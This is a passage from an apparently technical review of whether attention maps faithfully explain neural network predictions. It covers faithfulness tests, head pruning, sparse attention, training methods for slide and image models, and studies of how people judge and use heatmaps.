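The other replaces the weight in this product with a relevance score from layer-wise relevance propagation, and again combines the results across layers.

Serrano and Smith used a similar product to rank words and sentences in simpler classifiers, and in the headline example it equals each word's contribution. In a transformer, the gradient also reflects everything later layers do with the information, including the feed-forward networks. The product only approximates the contribution there, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes.

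These maps are no longer attention alone:

| Method | What it uses | Different map for each class? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout and flow | Attention weights and a fixed share for the residual connection | No |
| Weights times vector length | Attention weights and the vectors they multiply | No |
| Weights times gradients | Attention weights and gradients of the class score | Yes |
| Relevance times gradients | Relevance scores and gradients of the class score | Yes |

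If a map from the last two rows passes a test, that gives a developer a reason to show the map, but not to trust the raw weights.

### The faithfulness violation test

Liu and colleagues designed a test for the missing sign. It works as follows:

1. Find the input element with the largest explanation score, ignoring its sign.
2. Remove that element and record the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction, ΔC = p(x) − p(x without the element).
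3. Count a violation if the score and ΔC have opposite signs.

An attention weight is always positive, so it fails as an explanation if removing the most attended element makes the model more confident. This violation occurs in the headline, where removing "Film" raises the probability of a negative label from 0.62 to 0.80.

They ran the test on nine datasets, mostly text, and averaged the results over three ways of removing an element. The two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answer questions about images. The other models combine attention with recurrent, convolutional or image networks. The table gives the percentage of violations.

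| Explanation | Other attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Attention weights | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Weights times vector length | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Rollout | not tested | 43.4 |
| Input times gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Weights times gradients | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Chefer and colleagues, relevance times gradients | not tested | 26.5 |
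| Chefer and colleagues, weights times gradients, all layers | not tested | 21.2 |

On transformers, attention weights and rollout did barely better than random scores. Chefer and colleagues' methods did best, but even the better one got the direction of the effect wrong for about one prediction in five. Multiplying the input by its gradient gives signed scores but did worse than random on transformers, so having a sign is not enough by itself. Almost every method also produced more violations when Liu and colleagues added layers to the simpler models.

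One visual question answering model attends to the objects in a photograph to answer questions such as what food it shows. When Liu and colleagues removed the tenth of the image regions with the most attention, the model often became more confident in its original answer, such as "donut". In many of these cases, the attention weights ranked the regions accurately by the size of their effect, but a user would have mistaken evidence against the answer for evidence in its favor. The weights violated the test in this way in about 40% of cases here, yet they did well on sufficiency, so the usual removal scores would not have exposed the problem.

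To find out which part of the gradient helps, Liu and colleagues separated its sign from its size:

| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weights times sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weights times size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weights times full gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Both parts reduce violations and work best together. The comparison does not include the gradient without the attention weights, so it does not show how much the weights themselves add.

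The test is strict in that it records only the direction of the change, so a rise in confidence of 0.001 counts as much as a rise of 0.5. In a long review, removing a single word may hardly change the output, and the direction is then close to random. The test also relies on reading a dark patch as "this supports the answer". Reading it as "this affects the answer" is a weaker claim, which can hold more often.

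The same experiments cast doubt on rollout more generally. On the transformers, its comprehensiveness was 0.073, compared with 0.028 for random scores, 0.136 for the last layer's weights, and 0.318 for Chefer and colleagues' product of weights and gradients. Abnar and Zuidema had found rollout better than the last layer, but they tested it on a model that reads only text. Both of Liu and colleagues' transformers combine text with images, and one of them has separate layers for attention between the two.

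### Removing whole heads

A map that averages over heads treats them as equally important. Researchers can check whether they are by setting each head's output to zero in turn and measuring how much worse the model performs.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed each of the 96 encoder heads in a large English-to-French transformer, one at a time. The BLEU score changed significantly in only eight cases, and in four of those the translations improved. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) reports no significant change from removing any single head in a summarization model, even heads that seemed to perform a recognizable task. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that removing one harmful head from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, raised average recall by up to 1.2%.

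A head may be in use even if removing it changes nothing, because another head may carry the same information. Michel and colleagues found limits to this redundancy when they removed all but one head from a layer. Most layers still worked, but doing this to the last layer that links the translation to the source sentence lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found some evidence that attention weights show which heads matter in translation. For each encoder head, they averaged the highest weight it gave to any token, excluding the end-of-sentence marker. Heads with high averages were mostly also the ones that relevance propagation ranked as important. The clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which had low maximum weights and tended to attend to the rarest words in the sentence.

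They then continued training the model with an adjustable gate on every head and a penalty for each gate that stayed open. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads this way lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. The last heads to be removed were those with clear roles, such as attending to the neighboring word. Because the encoder kept learning, the remaining heads may have taken over work from the removed ones. The result therefore shows how few heads the task needs, and the original model may have used more.

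High weights are a worse guide in large language models. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is, and researchers had taken this as a sign that a head is inactive. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, 2025). For each input, they zeroed the outputs of heads that looked inactive and measured how many they could remove before accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by more than 1%.

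Researchers could remove 4.6% of heads on average when they chose heads by their average weight on the first token, and 12.2% when they used the best of their other scores for each model. The gap was widest for the OLMo-2 models, where the figures for one model were 1.5% and 19.5%. The comparison favors the other scores somewhat, because it takes the best of eleven for each model. Still, one of them, the average length of a head's output vectors relative to the other heads in its layer, was the best choice in eight of the 14 models. The first-token weight was best in three.

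In Kobayashi and colleagues' formula, a head's output depends on the tokens' transformed vectors as well as the attention weights. Whether a head puts all its weight on the first token or spreads it over many, it may output almost nothing if those tokens' vectors are short. Averaging attention over heads can therefore give a large share of the map to heads that hardly affect the model.

### Is a map closer to the mechanism more faithful?

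Rollout reads weights that the model uses, which may seem a good reason to prefer it to methods that work from outside the model. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested this idea, which they call the native-readout hypothesis, in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. The hypothesis is that, under a given removal test, a method should be more faithful the closer it is to the model's decision mechanism.

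Their main data were maps of semiconductor wafers, in which each pixel shows whether a chip passed or failed. The task was to sort the maps into nine classes, eight for defect patterns and one for no pattern. They trained two convolutional networks and two transformers. ViT-Tiny lets all image patches attend to each other and has a classification token, so they explained it with rollout. Swin-Tiny restricts attention to small windows and has no classification token, so they explained it with Grad-CAM, as they did the convolutional networks. They also applied RISE to all four models, a method that needs no access to a model's internals.

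The table shows deletion areas for one trained copy of each model, and smaller areas are better. Removed pixels were set to zero, the value for "no wafer here", in the first three columns of numbers and blurred in the last column.

| Model and its own map | Own map | Random order | RISE | Own map, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
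| ResNet18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

With zeros, rollout was far better than any of the Grad-CAM maps, two of which were about as good as a random order. The random areas are similar for all four models, so ViT-Tiny's advantage does not come from being easier to confuse. Comparing methods within ViT-Tiny is even more convincing, because the model stays the same. Averaged over three trained copies, the area was 0.211 for rollout and 0.367 for the last layer's attention. Grad-CAM on the same architecture had an area of 0.492. Combining the layers helped a great deal here, unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

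RISE is the main difficulty for the hypothesis because it beat every other map despite being the method furthest from the model's mechanism. Jia and colleagues respond that closeness to the mechanism predicts which built-in map suits which model, not which method is best overall. This much weaker claim may still be useful, since RISE needed 4,000 runs of the model per image and rollout needs one.

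Rollout's advantage also disappeared when pixels were blurred instead of set to zero. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small cluster of failed chips leaves enough of it visible for the model to recognize, which penalizes a map that marks the cluster precisely. They regard zeros as the natural choice for wafers. This is reasonable for pixels that record pass or fail, but the result then depends on how the test alters pixels as well as on the map.

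The ranking changed again on MVTec AD, a set of color photographs of products such as carpets and transistors. The models had to tell defective items from good ones, and all four had first learned from a large collection of ordinary photographs. Rollout had the worst deletion area of the models' own maps, at 0.770, while Grad-CAM on ResNet18 had the best, at 0.413. ViT-Tiny was also the least accurate model here, and Jia and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each model, so they could not isolate the cause.

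These photographs come with outlines of the actual defects, and rollout matched the outlines best, with an overlap score of 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for the Grad-CAM maps. An inspector comparing the four heatmaps with the products would probably have trusted rollout most, although it was the worst at finding the pixels its model relied on.

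## Training models so that their attention weights carry the evidence

Rollout and gradients improve the map without changing the model. Developers who control training can change the model so that its attention weights, or a set of scores learned alongside them, show what the prediction depends on. This may reduce the model's accuracy, and the map then explains the new model rather than the original.

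### Making the encoder's vectors differ

A recurrent encoder can mix words so thoroughly that all its vectors look alike, and then it hardly matters how attention weights them. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this with conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all n vectors in the text:

conicity = (1/n) Σₜ cos(hₜ, h̄)

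Conicity is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. For unrelated vectors of equal length, it is about 1/√n, which is 0.23 for a 19-word SST sentence and 0.07 for a 179-word IMDB review. The trained encoders had conicities of 0.68 and 0.69.

They tried two remedies. The "orthogonal" encoder subtracts from each new vector the part that points along the mean of the earlier ones. The "diversity" encoder keeps the usual design but adds a penalty during training:

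loss = classification loss + λ × conicity

On IMDB, the penalty lowered conicity to 0.08. The table shows the accuracy of both versions and, in the last column, that of a model that processes each word separately before attention.

| Dataset | Ordinary encoder | Diversity | Orthogonal | Separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| IMDB | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
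| Amazon reviews | 93.7 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 87.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 93.6 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 87.7 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| CNN questions | 63.1 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 37.4 |

The loss in accuracy is mostly small, but on the two sets of film reviews it removes nearly all the benefit of a recurrent encoder. Accuracy there is about the same as for the model in the last column, where each vector depends on only one word by design. On the other datasets, the diversity encoder is clearly more accurate than that model.

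Shuffling the attention weights now changed the output much more, and removing vectors in order of attention usually flipped decisions sooner. The shuffling result follows partly from the penalty itself, which forces the vectors apart. Both tests also measure the effect of vectors rather than words. If an encoder swapped the vectors for "Film" and "wastes", conicity would stay the same, but the attention map would shade the wrong word.

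Two other tests concern words. In the first, the average Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose by 65% in relative terms. It rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp reviews, for example, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. For the second, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate network to extract a few words from which the model could still predict the label. The share of attention on these words rose from 0.35 to 0.62 on SST and from 0.28 to 0.76 on the drug reaction tweets. The gain on Amazon reviews, from 0.35 to 0.40, is illusory because the extracts grew from 16% to 24% of the text. The penalty seems to tie weights more closely to words, at least in single-text classification.

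### Setting most weights to zero

Softmax gives every word some weight. Sparsemax, an alternative, subtracts a threshold κ from the raw scores and sets anything negative to zero:

αₜ = max(0, eₜ − κ)

The threshold is the value that makes the weights sum to one. From the raw scores that produced the headline's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sparsemax gives "Film" 0.85, "wastes" 0.15 and "talent" 0. The tidier-looking map is even more misleading, because "wastes" still supplies the whole negative score.

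In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) used three of Jain and Wallace's datasets to test whether sparse weights help. They correlated attention with the gradient importance of the input words and, separately, with that of the encoder's vectors. The table gives the mean Kendall's τ.

| Model and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax |
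|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

In the recurrent models, sparse weights ranked the vectors almost perfectly, partly because a vector with zero weight cannot affect the output. For words, the correlation fell in four of the six cases, and only the recurrent model on SST improved noticeably.

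The difference comes from the encoder. Meister and colleagues measured how widely the influence on each vector was spread over the words of the text, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). On IMDB, the recurrent model scored 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. Sparse attention picks out a few vectors, but each still summarizes much of the text.

In their results, importance tended to be less spread out over the words when the weights were sparser. The correlation between this spread and the sparsity setting, where higher values mean sparser weights, was negative in every case, from −0.41 to −0.94. This goes against their suggestion that sparsity may make importance more spread out. It is safer to conclude that sparse weights did not reliably identify the important words.

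More recent work makes attention sparse in every layer of a transformer, which also limits how much the layers can mix information between tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small transformers that add two-digit numbers. Both get the sums right, but the ordinary one spreads its attention widely. The sparse one first attends to the two digits it has to add, and then to the carried digit only when there is one. A reader can check this pattern because the steps of addition are known, which is rarely true of a language task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained language model as the drawback of this approach.

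### Comparing learned attention with random attention

In slide models, the encoder usually processes each patch separately, so mixing is less of a problem. The question is whether the attention weights matter to the prediction at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this for text by training models with equal weights. *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification* (2021) turns a similar comparison into a training signal for image models:

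effect = prediction with learned weights − average prediction with random weights

The three-patch slide from the section on tissue scores 1.2 with its learned weights. Its patch scores are −0.8, 4.0 and 2.0, so random weights would give 1.73 on average, and the effect of the learned weights is −0.53. The learned attention makes the correct answer, "infected", less likely than random attention would. Adding the same amount to every patch score would improve the prediction but leave the effect unchanged. To increase the effect, the model has to move weight towards patches that support the correct label more than the others do.

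Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology*, apply this idea to tissue slides under the name CIA-MIL. Removing the most attended patches lowered confidence more in CIA-MIL than in the standard slide model. They describe these experiments as qualitative.

Random weights can show whether attention matters, but not which change to it would matter most. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026), a later method from the same team, learns that change. It adds a second attention layer that shares the encoder and classifier with the first. Training rewards the second layer for weakening the correct prediction while keeping its raw scores close to those of the first. The user gets one map of the evidence for the prediction and another of the evidence against it, a distinction that a single attention map cannot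 show.

They tested the maps on bags of handwritten digits, where the correct evidence is known. In one task, the label depends on whether a bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. They used the standard model's reversed attention weights as its map of opposing evidence. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent.

| Task and explanation | Supporting evidence | Supporting and opposing, average |
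|---|---|---|
| 8s and 9s: standard attention | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| 8s and 9s: standard model, one digit at a time | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| 8s and 9s: CAR-MIL's two maps | 86.8 | 89.7 |
| Consecutive digits: standard attention | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| Consecutive digits: standard model, one digit at a time | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Consecutive digits: CAR-MIL's two maps | 85.7 | 84.6 |

On the first task, CAR-MIL's whole gain over standard attention comes from the opposing evidence. Running the standard model on one digit at a time did almost as well as CAR-MIL, with no special training. CAR-MIL had a clearer advantage on the second task, where a digit counts only if the bag also contains its neighbor, which a model cannot determine from one digit alone.

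The second map is harder to interpret on real slides. The method is supposed to find a small change in attention, and one version measures closeness by the average absolute difference between raw scores. On BRACS, a set of breast tissue slides, the two maps from this version had an average correlation of −0.67, so the second map was closer to a reversal of the first than to a small change in it.

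Neither method clearly reduces accuracy. The percentages in the table are AUC, except for BRACS, where they are balanced accuracy. CAR-MIL's figures are for the version that measures closeness by cosine.

| Task | Standard attention | CIA-MIL | CAR-MIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer type | 95.3 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| Lung cancer type | 97.6 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| TP53 mutation | 74.0 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| BRACS tissue class | 38.2 | 37.6 | 43.1 |
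| CAMELYON16 metastases | 98.7 | 99.2 | 99.3 |

The standard deviations are often as large as the differences, particularly for TP53.

### Finding how few patches suffice

Other developers leave the attention weights alone and train a separate component to select the evidence. Jung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *ReaMIL*, add a small network to a transformer for slides. It gives each patch a selection score zᵢ between 0 and 1. The transformer then processes three versions of every slide:

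- the full slide
- a "keep" version, with each patch vector multiplied by zᵢ
- a "drop" version, with each patch vector multiplied by 1 − zᵢ

Training pushes the model to classify the full and keep versions correctly and to give the true label a probability of at least τ on the keep version. It also penalizes the model if the drop version still supports that label. Two further penalties keep the selection small and its parts close together on the slide.

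Jung and colleagues measure the result by revealing patches in order of their selection scores and counting how many the model needs to give the true label a probability of 90%.

| Task | AUC before | AUC after | Patches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer type | 0.969 | 0.983 | 8.2 |
| Breast cancer type | 0.897 | 0.904 | 16.0 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.985 | 0.989 | 7.2 |

The lung slides average about 6,000 patches, so eight is a very small share. Accuracy did not fall, though some of the gain may come from extra training, because ReaMIL started from the finished baseline model and trained it further.

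It is less clear that the new training is why so few patches were enough. Jung and colleagues did not count patches for the baseline, saying that it has no selector to rank them. But its patches could be ranked in other ways, such as by running the model on one patch at a time. Another group's results on breast tissue, described below, suggest that ordinary attention models can often work with eight patches too.

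With the drop version, the average selection score on the lung slides was 0.002, or about 12 patches in 6,000. When those patches were removed, the model gave the true label a probability of 0.000, so it was almost certain that the slide showed the other of the two types of lung cancer. Yet a tumor usually covers many patches, and a pathologist could probably still recognize its type from the rest. The model seems to have learned in training to ignore evidence it could have used. The selected patches may be a faithful explanation of this model, but they would be a poor guide to where the evidence is on the slide.

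### Separating the choice of evidence from classification

Li and Su (2026) argue in *GCE-MIL* that attention is trained to classify slides and should not also have to identify the evidence. They want the prediction to stay the same when only the selected patches are kept, and to change when those patches are removed. They also want the soft scores used in training to give the same prediction as the final yes-or-no selection.

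Their add-on works with existing slide models:

1. A pathology model that links images with text compares each patch with eight descriptions, such as "gland formation" or "mitotic activity". Patch i matches description m to a degree rᵢₘ between 0 and 1.
2. A small network gives each patch a gate πᵢ between 0 and 1. Training holds the average gate to about 5%.
3. In attention models, the add-on adds log πᵢ to the raw attention score. This multiplies the patch's weight by πᵢ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one.
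4. At test time, it keeps the patches with gates above 0.5 and adds more until they cover every description.

Coverage of description m is

1 − Πᵢ (1 − πᵢrᵢₘ)

If two fully selected patches each match a description to a degree of 0.8, coverage is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. A third such patch would add only about 0.03, so the method favors patches that show something new.

The table shows the change in the task score, averaged over nine datasets, when the model keeps or loses the selected patches.

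| Selection | Keeping only these | Removing these |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Highest attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Highest gradients | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

These figures are probably less exact than they look, because the paper gives two different scores, 0.722 and 0.533, for GCE-MIL's selected patches alone in the same comparison, and its definitions describe both as the same quantity. GCE-MIL is well ahead of attention on both scores.

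The average classification F1 score across nine slide models also rose slightly, by 0.024. Adding concept descriptions from an outside model gives the classifier extra information, so better evidence selection may not be the only cause.

Li and Su also tested whether a slide contains more than one set of sufficient evidence. In a standard attention model trained on BRACS, they searched for sets of eight patches that were each enough to preserve the predicted class while lowering its probability by no more than 0.05. They found an average of 2.2 non-overlapping sets per slide, and at least two in 73% of slides. Removing the attended patches can therefore leave enough evidence for the same prediction, as when a review makes the same complaint in five sentences, so a low score on this test is weak evidence against an attention map. GCE-MIL's high score may partly mean that its training has eliminated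 these backup sets.

### Guiding image models with object outlines

For photographs, people can often mark where the evidence should be. *CAMAL* uses outlines of the objects to train image classifiers. What the paper calls attention is a Grad-CAM heatmap, not a set of attention weights, even in the transformers it tests. The loss compares the average heat inside and outside the outline:

loss = classification loss + λ × (heat outside − heat inside)

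The experiments cover six models on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. They mainly compare training on outlines with similar training that takes its target regions from CLIP. For a ResNet on the pet photographs, the overlap between heatmap and object was 67% with outlines and 2.5% with CLIP's regions. Across all models and datasets, the area under the deletion curve was 39% lower and the area under the insertion curve was 35.3% higher, both improvements.

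Accuracy was mostly higher than with ordinary training. On the pet images, it rose from 73.9% to 78.2% for ResNet but fell from 86.6% to 84.0% for one of the transformers. The larger drawback is the data required, because a person or program has to draw the outlines.

The better deletion and insertion scores suggest that the models came to rely more on the objects, but the scores come from different models as well as different heatmaps. A model that is more easily disrupted would have a lower deletion area even if its heatmap were no better. A comparison with random removal, like the one in Jia and colleagues' wafer experiments, would help rule this out. A heatmap that fills an outline may also score better because its shape is compact, as in Song and colleagues' experiments.

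### Is better localization better faithfulness?

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) argue in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that a heatmap can move onto the right region without explaining the model's predictions more faithfully. Their case study uses 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, covering three types of tumor. They trained a ResNet in the ordinary way and again with CGC, which rewards the model when flipping or cropping an image flips or crops its Grad-CAM heatmap to match. CGC doesn't use tumor outlines in training.

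| Measure | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hottest pixel lies in the tumor | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of heat in the tumor | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (high is good) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (low is good) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (high is good) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localization improved on both measures, but the three removal tests gave three different results. The study therefore shows no consistent improvement in faithfulness. It also does not show that faithfulness got worse, because the insertion and deletion areas varied by about 0.07 between test groups.

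Earlier research had found that the tumor type in these scans can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumor. For pituitary tumors, accuracy was above 94%, but the heatmap's hottest pixel lay in the tumor less than 13% of the time. If the model relies on the surrounding anatomy, a heatmap that marks the tumor would look better to a doctor but be less faithful to the model.

Akter and colleagues tested a different training method from CAMAL, and their claim that researchers cannot infer faithfulness from localization is consistent with CAMAL's results. In the *CAMAL* experiments, which measured faithfulness and localization separately, both improved. Training on outlines can plausibly improve both by changing what the model uses as well as where the heatmap falls. Whether it does so on medical scans with strong clues outside the outline remains to be tested.

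### When training and testing use the same objective

Training ReaMIL lowers the probability of the true label on the drop version, and the paper then reports this low probability as an evaluation result. The score is circular in this sense, but it comes from slides that were not used in training and shows that the trained model depends on the selected patches. Møller and colleagues' network instead searched for the best-scoring map of a fixed classifier.

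Training on partial inputs also makes such inputs less unfamiliar to the model in a removal test, as with Hase and colleagues' text models.

The circularity matters most when researchers compare a model trained like this with an ordinary one. In GCE-MIL, the classifier learns from slides in which the gates have already suppressed most patches. Keeping only the selected patches therefore gives it roughly the input it trained on, but gives the ordinary model input unlike its training data. The performance gap between the two reflects both better patch selection and the classifier's training on such reduced slides. Researchers could separate these effects by ranking the same trained model's patches in several ways, including by relevance propagation, and checking whether its own selector still does best.

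Tests that play no part in training, such as CAR-MIL's digit bags, are also more informative. In another such test, Li and Su compared their selected patches with tumor outlines that the model had never seen, and the overlap score for the standard attention model rose from 0.421 to 0.547. But this is evidence of localization rather than faithfulness, by Akter and colleagues' argument.

Planting clues, as Albuquerque and colleagues did, would be a stronger test for all these slide models. If planted pen marks were shown to change a prediction but the selected patches did not include the inked ones, the selection would have failed, even if it had scored well on removal.

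## Do attention maps match human judgement and help people?

A removal test doesn't show whether people will find an attention map clear or reasonable, so researchers also study how people respond to maps. Some studies check whether a map marks what a person would mark, and others test whether seeing the map helps people do a task. These results can differ. For example, a doctor may agree with a heatmap but diagnose no better with it.

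### Comparing a map with people's marks

To measure agreement, researchers ask people to mark the words or image regions they need for a task and compare the marks with the attention map. They can use rank correlation if the marks are graded, and they measure overlap if the marks are yes-or-no. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) uses two overlap scores for medical scans. One is the share of a map's total heat that lies inside the marked area. The other selects as many of the map's hottest pixels as the annotator marked and gives the share that lie inside that area.

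Suppose an annotator marks only "wastes" in "Film wastes talent". The attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 score 0.3 on the first measure and 0 on the second, because "Film" ranks first. A map of contribution sizes scores 0.85 and 1, so here the more faithful map also agrees better with the annotator. But in the variant from the first section, "wastes" had a weight of 0.8 while "Film" supplied most of the negative score. That attention map scores 0.8 and 1, although it gives little weight to the word that decided the label.

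### Where people look to answer a question about a picture

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected human attention maps from about 800 online workers. Each worker saw a blurred photograph with a question, such as how many players are visible, and rubbed parts of the image with the mouse to sharpen them.

Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task and tested each by asking other people to answer from the partly sharpened images. These people were right 75.2% of the time when the workers who sharpened the images had seen only the question, 78.7% when the workers had also seen the answer, and 71.2% when they had seen the sharp photograph as well. With the original photograph, people were right 80.0% of the time. They chose the version that showed workers the question and answer, and collected maps for 58,475 training and 1,374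 validation pairs of questions and images. The maps therefore show what a person who knows the answer thinks someone else needs to see, which may differ from where people look while working out the answer.

To compare maps, they shrank each one to a 14-by-14 grid and correlated the rankings of the cells. The table shows the mean correlations with the human maps. The last column leaves out human maps that resemble a fixed blob in the middle of the image.

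| Map | All validation pairs | Without center-heavy human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention network, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Prediction of where people look with no question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Fixed blob in the center | 0.458 | zero or below by design |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

Both models matched people much less well than a fixed central blob did. People tend to ask about objects in the middle of a photograph, so any map that favors the center scores well. Without the center-heavy maps, the question-blind prediction's correlation with people fell below zero and the models' correlation stayed slightly above it, which Das and colleagues consider promising. But the models' correlation also fell by more than half, so part of their agreement with people probably came from favoring the center.

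The more accurate model agreed slightly better with people, but comparing two models gives only weak evidence of a trend. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) also links better performance to closer agreement with people, for two older kinds of network that answer questions about a text. It reports no such link for XLNet, a transformer that outperformed both, so a model can evidently do well without attending to what people attend to.

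### Words that people mark

Attention seems to match human judgement better in text classification. Sen and colleagues (2020) asked people to highlight the words that mattered for classifying a text, then compared these with the attention weights of several recurrent models. Bibal and colleagues report that the annotators agreed with each other about 70% of the time, and that the weights of models that read in both directions aligned well with the annotators' choices, especially for words they agreed on.

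The 70% figure should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If it counts all words, two people who each highlighted a random fifth of a text would agree on 68% of them, mostly words that neither highlighted. Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) reported a κ above 0.8 when people judged whether the three most attended words in each of 200 texts were relevant to the prediction. But judges can also agree that a word is irrelevant, so a high κ does not show that they found the attended words relevant.

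Eye tracking shows which words people look at without asking for their opinion. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compared the four words that a sentiment classifier attended to most with the four that readers looked at most. The overlap was about 50% on one dataset and 40% on another, in both cases higher than the overlap with random words. However, readers may look at a word for a long time because it is rare or hard to parse, so the comparison doesn't directly measure which words they used to judge the sentiment.

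### Akula and Zhu's trust experiment

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, set aside the dispute over faithfulness and asked whether attention maps would increase people's trust in a model and reliance on it in tasks where attention does correlate with other importance measures. They chose image classification because earlier papers had reported such a correlation for it, and used VGG-16, a convolutional network, to identify bird species.

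They recruited 180 people from a university psychology pool, none with a background in computer vision, and assigned them at random to nine groups. Everyone first saw images with the network's predictions. One group saw nothing else. Five groups also saw heatmaps, each from a different method, and three saw other kinds of explanation:

- how much a concept such as stripes mattered to the prediction
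- which features had to be present or absent for the prediction
- how the image would have to change to get a different prediction

The participants then predicted where the network would succeed or fail. Justified positive trust is the share of the network's correct answers that a person expected to be correct, and justified negative trust is the share of its errors that the person expected. For example, if the network gets 80 of 100 images right and a person expects success on 60 of those 80 and failure on 5 of the other 20, justified positive trust is 75% and justified negative trust is 25%. Reliance is proportional to the sum of the two scores. These measures are good because always expecting the network to succeed does not improve the total.

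None of the heatmap groups differed significantly in trust or reliance from the group without explanations. The groups that saw concepts or changed images did significantly better than the heatmap groups. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the heatmaps 1.5 to 2.1 for usefulness and the other explanations 6.1 to 7.4. In another task, people rated the relative reliability of three networks from their explanations, and those who saw heatmaps did no better than those who saw none.

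These data do not fully support the paper's title, because none of the five heatmaps shows learned attention weights. The heatmaps came from CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and SmoothGrad, which are importance measures of the kind researchers usually compare with attention. Akula and Zhu also took the correlation between attention and importance from earlier work and did not test it on their network.

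The null result is also imprecise. With about 20 people per group, the difference between two groups must be about 0.9 standard deviations or larger for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The paper does not give each group's trust and reliance scores, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

In the experiment, heatmaps did not noticeably help novices predict when a bird classifier would fail. Real attention maps look much the same, so they may well be just as unhelpful. But a faithful explanation can still be useless to a novice, so the experiment cannot show whether attention explains a model's output.

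### Clinicians with real attention weights

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) tested learned attention weights with potential users. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by study design, such as randomized trial or systematic review. A transformer suggested a label with its probability, and the interface highlighted words in the abstract according to their attention weights. After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the probability and the highlighted words had been.

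They gave the probability average ratings above 4. The highlighted words did much worse, and the ratings depended on the display:

| Type of article | Background color | Bar under each word |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | 1.75 |
| Broad synthesis | 2.32 | 1.57 |
| Non-randomized trial | 2.09 | 1.63 |

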